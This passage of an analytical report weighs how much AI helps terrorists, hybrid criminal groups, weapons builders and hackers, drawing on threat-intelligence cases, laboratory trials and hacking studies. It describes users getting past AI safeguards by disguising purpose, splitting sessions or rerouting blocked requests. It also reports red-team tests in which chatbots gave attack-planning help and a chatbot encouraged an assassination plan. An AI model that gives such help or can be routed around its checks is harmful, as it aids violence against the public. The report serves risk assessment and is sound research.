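Some claims of mixed motives may be false. Sicarii, a ransomware brand, used Hebrew text and claimed an extremist Jewish ideology, while offering financial incentives for attacks on Arab or Muslim states. Check Point Research found inconsistencies suggesting that this identity may be a performance or a false flag. If so, Sicarii may be an ordinary criminal business, and we could learn nothing about hybrid groups from its use of AI.

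Poor quality control is weaker evidence against hybrids, because inexperience could explain it equally well. GTG-5004, the British ransomware seller who depended on Claude, had no known political aims and charged about as much as CyberVolk. Anthropic judged the seller's software capable, which suggests that a purely criminal novice can gain at least as much from AI as FunkSec did, though different analysts examined the two programs.

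### Motives or resources?

To measure the effect of mixed motives, we would need to compare groups with similar resources. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Motive | Members | Successful attacks per year without AI | Successful attacks per year with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Profit | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | Profit and politics | 5 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| C | Profit and politics | 20 | 40 | 88 | 48 |

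C gains 38 more attacks than A, but 36 of those come from its larger membership. Mixed motives add only 2 when membership is equal, as the difference between A and B shows. But if C's cause attracted its 15 extra members, the 36 attacks are also partly an effect of its motives. Holding resources equal would then leave out the main way in which mixed motives help.

The four real cases are not enough to separate these effects. Greyvibe and the North Korean workers seem to have gained the most, and both had far more support than FunkSec or CyberVolk. The North Korean state recruits workers and organises false identities, but a criminal company with the same staff could presumably run much the same fraud. This weakly suggests that resources matter more than the mixture of motives. The evidence is weak partly because FunkSec stopped in March 2025, while Greyvibe was still active in April 2026,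 when it could use much better models.

Non-hybrid groups also use AI heavily. TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) found that state-aligned groups used AI in more stages of their attacks in the first half of 2026. SecurityWeek argues that Greyvibe's reliance on AI does not show what kind of group it is, because all attackers now use AI to work faster and at greater scale.

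Better evidence would come from a group that took on a second motive while keeping the same members and AI tools. CyberVolk moved from activism into ransomware in 2024, but there is no record of what AI it used before or after.

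## Terrorists and the crime-terror nexus

Terrorists often need money, weapons or false documents that they can't get legally, and some turn to criminals for them. AI could replace some of the help criminals provide, which would spare terrorists the risk of trusting an outsider. But it could also lead the two groups to work together more, because criminals are ahead of most terrorists in using AI and can pass on what they know.

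### How crime and terrorism connect

*Crime–Terror Continuum* (Makarenko, 2004) describes a scale with organised crime at one end and terrorism at the other. Near either end, groups form alliances, as when terrorists buy weapons from smugglers. Closer to the middle, groups adopt the other side's methods. Terrorists may sell drugs, for example, and criminals may bomb officials. In the middle, the two converge, and a single group pursues both political and criminal aims. Groups can move in either direction along the scale as their circumstances change.

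Alliances between terrorists and organised criminals seem fairly uncommon. *Dogs and Cats Living Together* (Phillips and Schiele, 2023) found evidence that 50 of 395 terrorist groups had cooperated with organised crime between 1998 and 2005. Secret deals are easy to miss, so the true number may be higher. Cooperation was more common among groups that were older, deadlier, involved in the drug trade or allied with other terrorists. Phillips and Schiele explain this pattern as a trade-off between efficiency and security. A criminal partner may do a job better than the terrorists could, but could also betray them.

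Basra and Neumann (2016), in *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures*, studied individuals instead of organisations. They profiled 79 European jihadists with criminal pasts and concluded that criminal and terrorist groups were recruiting from the same neighbourhoods, prisons and circles of friends rather than merging. Of the 79, 65% had a history of violent crime and at least 57% had been in prison. Because the sample includes only jihadists with criminal pasts, it can't show how common such pasts are among jihadists in general.

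Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that lasting relationships between criminal networks and terrorists did not appear widespread in the EU in 2025, but that they used similar methods and occasionally worked together.

### Which criminal help AI could replace

Crime has paid for many terrorist plots. A study by Emilie Oftedal, cited by Basra and Neumann, found that nearly 40% of 40 jihadist plots in Europe between 1994 and 2013 drew on the proceeds of crime. But three-quarters of the plots cost less than €9,000, and the French finance minister put the cost of the November 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130 people, at no more than €30,000. A lack of money rarely stops plots this cheap, so AI-assisted fraud would add little to them. It could matter more to an organisation that pays fighters and holds territory.

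AI can do some of the forgery that terrorists need. Amedy Coulibaly, one of the January 2015 Paris attackers, used a fake payslip to get a €6,000 loan. An image generator could produce such a payslip today. The network behind the November attacks needed false papers to rent cars and safe houses and to cross borders. It bought them from a professional forger in Brussels, who apparently did not know what they were for. A language model can't print a convincing passport, so terrorists would probably still need a forger for that.

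AI helps terrorists most where they would otherwise hire a hacker or programmer. An AI agent can do much of that work, and using one avoids the risk that a human supplier will recognise them and go to the police. The dealer who sold Coulibaly his guns did so, but only after the attacks, when Coulibaly was on the news. An AI company may notice suspicious requests, but terrorists can avoid that by running an open-weight model themselves.

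AI does much less to replace criminal contacts who can supply guns than those who can supply digital services, and it does nothing to replace experience of violence. We therefore expect AI to make terrorists less reliant on criminals for digital services but to leave the weapons trade between them mostly unchanged.

### Propaganda, translation and security advice

According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, supporters of the Islamic State began experimenting with generative AI around 2023. They started with images, then used chatbots to translate texts and AI voices to read them. In August 2023, an unofficial media outlet published advice on using ChatGPT anonymously. After the Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Al-Qaeda's supporters also took an interest,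 and one media group aligned with al-Qaeda announced online AI workshops in early 2024.

In June 2025, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers of its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty. It soon retracted the claim, perhaps because other jihadists had ridiculed it. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's advice shallow. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a halal business, such as selling modest fashion.

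Europol reports that extremists in the EU used AI in 2025 to make propaganda, boost recruitment and do preliminary research for attacks. Much of the AI-generated material was hateful but legal, partly because most AI tools do not generate illegal content.

AI clearly saves propagandists labour, but there is much less evidence that it wins them recruits. Terrorist movements already published more than most people would ever read, and attention is harder to get now that everyone else can produce more content too. People also tend to become terrorists through friends, relatives and personal crises, and better-translated propaganda doesn't replace these. A chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager every night might come closer to doing so, but there is little evidence so far that terrorist groups have recruited people this way.

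### Boko Haram's AI teams

The best evidence that a terrorist group uses AI in combat comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. The former members said both of its main factions used AI to help with weapons, tactics and security, and to review missions afterwards. Their accounts contradicted the common view that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda.

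The factions had dedicated AI teams. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that foreign jihadist networks first trained the teams, which included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. One former fighter said the appeal of AI was its accuracy, because trial and error "can kill you."

Using AI has not always kept terrorist groups' fighters alive. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province, used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

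Other advice seems to have been more useful. According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, a former member said the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units instead of large numbers of fighters. In principle, the group could have learned this from military manuals, which have long taught it, but fighters can't ask a manual follow-up questions. A former member quoted in ADF Magazine said users could speak their questions aloud. For fighters who struggle to read a foreign manual, the realistic alternative to AI may have been trial and error.

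These are the recollections of 27 people who left the group, and we can't work out from them how many more attacks succeeded because of AI. They do suggest that AI made already skilled members more capable, since the group assigned its experts to use it. Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and a war in which to test the AI's advice, all of which a lone attacker in Europe lacks.

Making such a group even slightly more capable could do a lot of harm. If an insurgency kills 1,000 people a year and AI makes it 5% deadlier, it will kill 50 more people a year. Terrorist attacks in the EU killed six people in 2025, according to Europol, so AI would have to make those attacks more than nine times as deadly to add 50 deaths.

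### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack with AI's help. More than a billion people now use AI, so we would expect some plotters to be among them even if AI were useless for planning attacks.

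On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck as it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information with warnings. The FBI described the case as an apparent suicide, and it may not count as terrorism. Livelsberger's military training probably taught him more than ChatGPT did, so the most likely uplift was some time saved on searching.

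In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He believed that people should not be brought into existence. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, with sending him a large quantity of a chemical used in bombs. Park died in custody before trial.

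The chatbot may have made Bartkus's research easier, but people were building similar bombs decades before chatbots existed. If the chatbot had refused to answer, he could have looked elsewhere. The chemicals may have been harder to get from another source, and if the criminal charges were accurate, another person supplied them.

An older case suggests that a chatbot could instead strengthen an attacker's resolve. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, which gave him encouragement rather than technical knowledge. Chail was mentally ill, and we can't know whether he would have gone without it. But a study that tests only whether AI improves people's plans would miss this kind of uplift.

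Chatbots can still give dangerous help. DW reports that in July 2026 the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses and got usable information 32% of the time. In November, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had gotten such help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These tests show that safeguards often fail, but they don't measure uplift or whether a real plotter could have carried out the plan.

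### 764 and the Com network

The overlap that Basra and Neumann found in neighbourhoods and prisons also exists online. The Com is a loose network of online groups with many young members. Europol divides it into three branches, which focus on cybercrime, extortion (often sexual), and physical violence such as arson and stabbings. The group 764 belongs to the extortion branch. Its members befriend children, then blackmail them into sexual acts or self-harm. Canada listed 764 as a terrorist organisation in December 2025.

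Many people in the Com have no clear political goal and want status within the network. Some also want to bring about society's collapse. Members are hard to classify as ideological or criminal attackers because the same person may extort a company for money and a child for status.

*Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that members of the cybercrime groups Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$ have also belonged to violent extremist groups. The name of a related group, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, combines those two names with ShinyHunters. Neves argues that shared members could bring AI skills to extremists, who use AI in less advanced ways than cybercriminals do.

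Neves found people active in both crime and extremism advertising AI tools in extremist channels, sometimes with giveaways. One tool was advertised as able to find and expose a person's private details in seconds, and another as providing AI agents to control malware on a victim's computer. These advertisements are weak evidence that the tools work, because some sellers in this market cheat. GTG-50021, for example, sold fake access to Claude.

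Neves counts at least 5,040 people and organisations harmed or killed in cases connected to the Com over five years. Most of the methods are older than today's AI, and the figure doesn't separate out cases that involved AI. But AI could plausibly increase the total by reducing the work abusers must do to win each victim's trust, as it does for investment scammers.

### Why terrorists keep to familiar methods

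Most terrorist attacks are simple. Europol counted 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025. Lone attackers carried out 12 of them, nine with a blade. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke note, but his main weapon was a truck.

Researchers have long found that terrorists are conservative about weapons. Adam Dolnik's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) argues that most groups improve their existing methods gradually, and that radical innovation is rare. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Audrey Kurth Cronin found that violent groups adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and easy to hide. Chatbots fit this description well, which helps explain why terrorists use them. But an unfamiliar attack planned with a chatbot's help may still be expensive, complicated and hard to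 hide.

Unfamiliar attacks are also unreliable. Suppose a familiar attack has an 80% chance of killing two people, and a new one has a 2% chance of killing 50. The expected deaths are 1.6 for the familiar attack and 1 for the new one. If AI raises the new attack's chance of success to 10%, its expected deaths rise to 5, and someone trying to maximise deaths would switch. But the new attack would still fail 90% of the time, and the plotters might go to prison without having killed anyone. A cell that expects only one chance could reasonably choose the familiar attack. Analysts can therefore overstate the risk if they assume that terrorists choose whichever attack has the highest expected deaths.

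Practice improves reliability, and advice is a poor substitute for it. The Islamic State became good at making car bombs through years of trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Broekaert and Clarke write that the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many skilled engineers had died. AI might now preserve more of what such engineers know, but only what they can put into words.

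Preparing something new also creates more chances to get caught. In September 2025, Belgian police found two young men who were trying to make explosives for an attack on a public figure, and Europol says their internet searches gave them away. Chatbot conversations can leave similar, often more detailed evidence.

Groups must also keep their supporters' approval. After the AI newsreader appeared, Islamic State supporters argued about whether they could use tools that unbelievers had trained. They blurred the newsreader's face in later videos, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living creatures. A weapon that kills indiscriminately might provoke more objections than the newsreader did, particularly if some of the dead belong to the community the group says it is defending.

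Finally, a cyberattack may be a poor way for terrorists to get the attention they want or to kill many people. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, wrote in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead, but he later revised this because many had come to want both. The victims of a cyberattack may see only a blank screen, and the system's operator may blame a technical fault. Leaders warned of terrorist cyberattacks for years after 2001, yet investigators have still not confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

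That record is good evidence that terrorists found other methods more attractive. It is weaker evidence about the future, because they may have preferred those methods partly for lack of skill, and AI agents now supply much of that skill. Terrorists' desire for spectacle could also lead them to innovate. The September 11 attacks drew so much attention partly because they were unprecedented.

### Attackers without supporters

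Much of this restraint depends on belonging to a group. A lone attacker has no leader to veto a plan, no donors to offend and no community to protect. Bartkus, who thought nobody should be born, had no obvious reason to limit the number of victims. Some people in the Com seem to value violence for its own sake. AI might therefore be most dangerous when used by the people whom research on terrorist organisations describes least well.

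Attackers who work alone are usually expected to do little damage. Europol suggests that simple attacks may reflect inexperience or the lack of a network to provide resources and guidance. Until now, the least restrained attackers have generally been among the least capable. AI could weaken that link by giving lone attackers some of the guidance a network would have provided.

Even with AI, a loner would still need materials, practice and the patience to work on a plan for months, and would have no experienced colleague to notice when the AI was wrong. Attackers who work alone may also still want an audience. Livelsberger left notes saying that Americans pay attention only to spectacle and violence, and members of the Com perform for one another. People like this may prefer a quick attack with a familiar weapon to an ambitious one that could fail without anyone noticing.

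Lone attackers are hard to stop partly because they have no accomplices who might inform on them. If one of them uses a commercial chatbot to plan an attack, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only outsider with a chance to notice.

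## Weapons that need materials and practical skill

AI can write the software for a rocket, but someone still has to build and launch the rocket. Biological work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by watching others and practising. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI can help a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information. AI helps less, at least for now, when the difficulty lies in carrying out procedures that require feel and judgement.

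### A missile cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic reports that a cell in northern Yemen, which it calls GTG-87001, used Claude in three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write programs to steer and stabilise a weapon in flight. Its members ran several Claude instances at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one checking the code.

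Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but its members got others through by hiding the software's purpose and splitting the work across sessions. They also test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

According to Anthropic, the weapons builders in its report already had the hardware they were writing software for and knew how to work with it. AI therefore seems to have done programming for people who had much of what else they needed. We can't tell how much it helped, because we don't know whether the builders could have found human programmers or how long those programmers would have taken. We also can't judge the quality of Claude's software from the failed test, since the fault could have been in the rocket.

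Physical testing limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a team takes eight weeks to build each test rocket and four weeks to revise the software. Revising the software instantly would shorten each round from 12 weeks to eight if the team does the two tasks in sequence, but would save no time if it does them in parallel. AI could still make each test more likely to succeed, which matters a lot when every failure destroys a rocket.

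Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude, so the ban couldn't undo all the help the cell had received. Anthropic doesn't name an organisation behind the cell or establish a motive, so we can't say whether the cell was ideological or hybrid.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tested how well models write this kind of software by having them program a simulated drone to fly into a vehicle. Claude Opus 5 did best, hitting a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches. Across all nine settings, which included vehicles that were camouflaged or trying to escape, it hit 20% of the time. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, hit 1.6% of the time, so a group that had to run its own model would have gotten much less help with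 this task. The tests used no hardware, and Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

That constraint is weaker for small drones, because their parts are much easier to buy than a ballistic missile's. Anthropic describes a Russian group, GTG-27005, that used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The group was probably a small team of freelancers who also did civilian work. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no attack. Anthropic couldn't verify the group's claim that it had Russian government funding.

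AI can also help people obtain materials. In another of Anthropic's cases, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries who could supply European-made goods with both military and civilian uses. Claude also drafted purchase requests that hid who would use the goods. How many of the goods arrived is unclear, but Claude did work that a procurement clerk would otherwise have done.

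### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on AI and practical skill comes from the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which the nonprofit Active Site ran. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

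Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three were the core steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory, a list of materials and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

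Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

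The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI against 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better at 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

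*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger, 4.16-fold gain on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Yet the models alone often did better than novices using them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

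One likely reason for the gap is that reading can't replace practice. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that bad advice was also to blame. It examined participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces and method, a step that requires no manual skill.

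Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of their choices as correct. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with the right combination and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at the practical work. But 17 of the 29 who chose correctly failed, so the practical work would have remained a substantial barrier even with better advice.

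The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what novices could do with today's models. But it may also have made the work too easy. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, and participants did not have to combine the steps into a complete project or hide from the police.

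### What forecasters made of the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results before they came out. The median prediction was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

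The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double their initial estimate. That makes sense if most outbreaks would come from experienced people, or if attackers would still face other obstacles.

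The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. The forecasters made that estimate before the reanalysis showed how often the older models had given wrong advice, so it may be too low. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat yet.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of how far money, scientists and intent can take an ideological group. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse, so the cult had little of the restraint that limits most terrorists to familiar methods. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical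 Terrorism Threat* (2011).

The cult's biological attacks, by contrast, are not known to have harmed anyone. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and sprayed what it produced from trucks and a rooftop. Much of what we know about these attempts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on the accounts of key insiders. Bleek concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, avoid infecting its own members and spread the product effectively.

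Better advice might have prevented the mistakes that came from ignorance. The head of the biological programme had studied virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. An AI model without safeguards could have filled some gaps in his knowledge, and he might have learned from it that his product was probably harmless. The model could not have given him a dangerous strain. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase. Advice alone also could not have given him the hands-on skill in growing bacteria that Danzig considers essential.

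Other failures had little to do with knowledge. The cult released its supposed toxin even though the substance had no effect on mice and a member who fell into a tank of it showed no signs of illness. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. An AI adviser might have given him a more accurate account, but he could have ignored it, just as the cult ignored the results in mice. The cult also repeatedly shelved its programmes for fear of the police, although the authorities were remarkably slow to pursue it.

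Danzig thinks Aum's chemical programme did better than its biological one partly because a trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe". The cult could also buy the necessary equipment and materials openly. This suggests that written advice could help an untrained group more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. It would have helped Aum less, since the cult made sarin in the 1990s without AI.

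When an attack requires overcoming several obstacles, AI can greatly increase a group's chance of success and still leave it very low. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group must overcome four obstacles and has a 10% chance with each. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI raises its chance with two of them to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 400, which is 25 times as high, but the group would still almost certainly fail. Even so, the increase would matter for an attack that could kill many thousands of people.

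Aum kept trying for years, and it had other weapons to turn to when biology failed. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A group that used AI might give up on biology sooner and concentrate on a method that works, which would make it more dangerous even if its biology did not improve.

### State-supported biologists

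Anthropic's September report also includes five biological cases. They involve working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases are therefore evidence about people with laboratories and training, and provide very little evidence about terrorists.

In one case, a platform gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. One request was for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. The researchers planned to study the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, and the platform's developer later sent such requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

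In another case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to weak ones, which mostly helped with planning, data analysis and writing. Anthropic considers that uplift limited. The stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could be used to cause harm.

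The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. Both researchers described largely medical aims, and one asked Claude to keep the identity of some substances vague in official progress reports. This secrecy is suspicious, but researchers also have commercial and bureaucratic reasons for it.

The Next Web quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced." The company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, and the scientists may not have known either. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of researchers worked without being told its purpose. In such a programme, the people in charge have the motive, and a researcher asking an AI questions may sincerely believe the work is medical.

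These cases are also a small part of what such scientists do with AI. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Saving a scientist a few weeks on a grant application is uplift, but it adds harm only if the research leads to a weapon or an accident.

### Novices or trained groups?

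The computer-based tests suggest that novices gain the most from AI, but the laboratory trial doesn't. Novices have the most to gain because they start from nothing, and they greatly outnumber experts, so AI could matter even if it made only a few of them dangerous. But they can't easily tell when an AI is wrong, and a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't carry it out.

The opposing view is that trained groups gain the most because they can act on advice. An analysis from the University of Cambridge argues that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, what a group can already do and its capacity to absorb help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them work through far more designs. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet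 lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, but a gain in one procedure can't show how much AI speeds up a whole project.

Trials with experts have so far mostly tested written answers and plans. In a 2024 OpenAI study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that working scientists use AI heavily but find it less helpful in the lab, so practical work probably limits experts' gains too.

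The people who gain most may be somewhere in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of a neighbouring discipline. Aum's virologist was in that position because he had to work with bacteria. He had a laboratory, staff, money and a leader determined to kill, but lacked knowledge that other biologists had. The Yemeni cell may be a similar case in engineering, if it knew its hardware but was short of programmers.

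Trained groups currently seem more likely than novices to build a working weapon of this kind with AI's help. Few trained people want to cause mass deaths, but the number of novices who might try is harder to estimate. Better models should narrow the gap between novices and trained groups by giving novices fewer wrong answers, and laboratory robots could narrow it further by doing some of the practical work. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, would give a much better idea of how much the gap has already narrowed.

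## What studies of many attackers show

Researchers can test hacking more directly than weapons building, because volunteers can attack a practice network without endangering anyone. These trials can measure how much AI helps the volunteers, but not how much it helps real attackers. Studies of real attackers describe how they used AI, but don't show what they would have done without it.

### Novices and experts in hacking trials

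*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks. Half could use AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

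AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Both results suggest that novices gained more, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant, and neither were most of the other gains. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial can't show who would gain most on those.

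AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Outside a trial, such help might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than the number who succeed. The AI models' safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those who were refused had to follow up three or more times. An attacker with an unrestricted model would lose less time.

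These results were soon out of date. In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

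Suppose a novice has no chance of completing an attack, a technically trained person has a 5% chance and an expert has a 90% chance. If an agent raises all three to 95%, the novice gains 95 percentage points, the trained person 90 and the expert 5. RAND's technical participants were closer to the trained person than to the expert, because nearly all of them failed the harder attacks. An agent would therefore have helped them almost as much as it would have helped the novices. The challenges used vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, so an agent's success there doesn't show that it would get past an alert security team.

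Human skill mattered more in a test that let people choose their own route. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical networks. The AI group found more real weaknesses and reached more of the network, although the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The same AI working alone did not get into any internal machines.

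In this test, AI multiplied people's skill more than it replaced it, although a stronger model might have broken in by itself. The main comparison averages the results of experienced and inexperienced testers, so it shows that AI helped but not whom it helped most. Yu and colleagues also found that people with AI attacked systems outside the permitted area much more often than people without it. Real attackers have no permitted area, but AI could lead them to targets they had not planned to attack, as it did at the Monterrey water utility.

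Hacking competitions suggest that experts gain more from AI than novices do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results.

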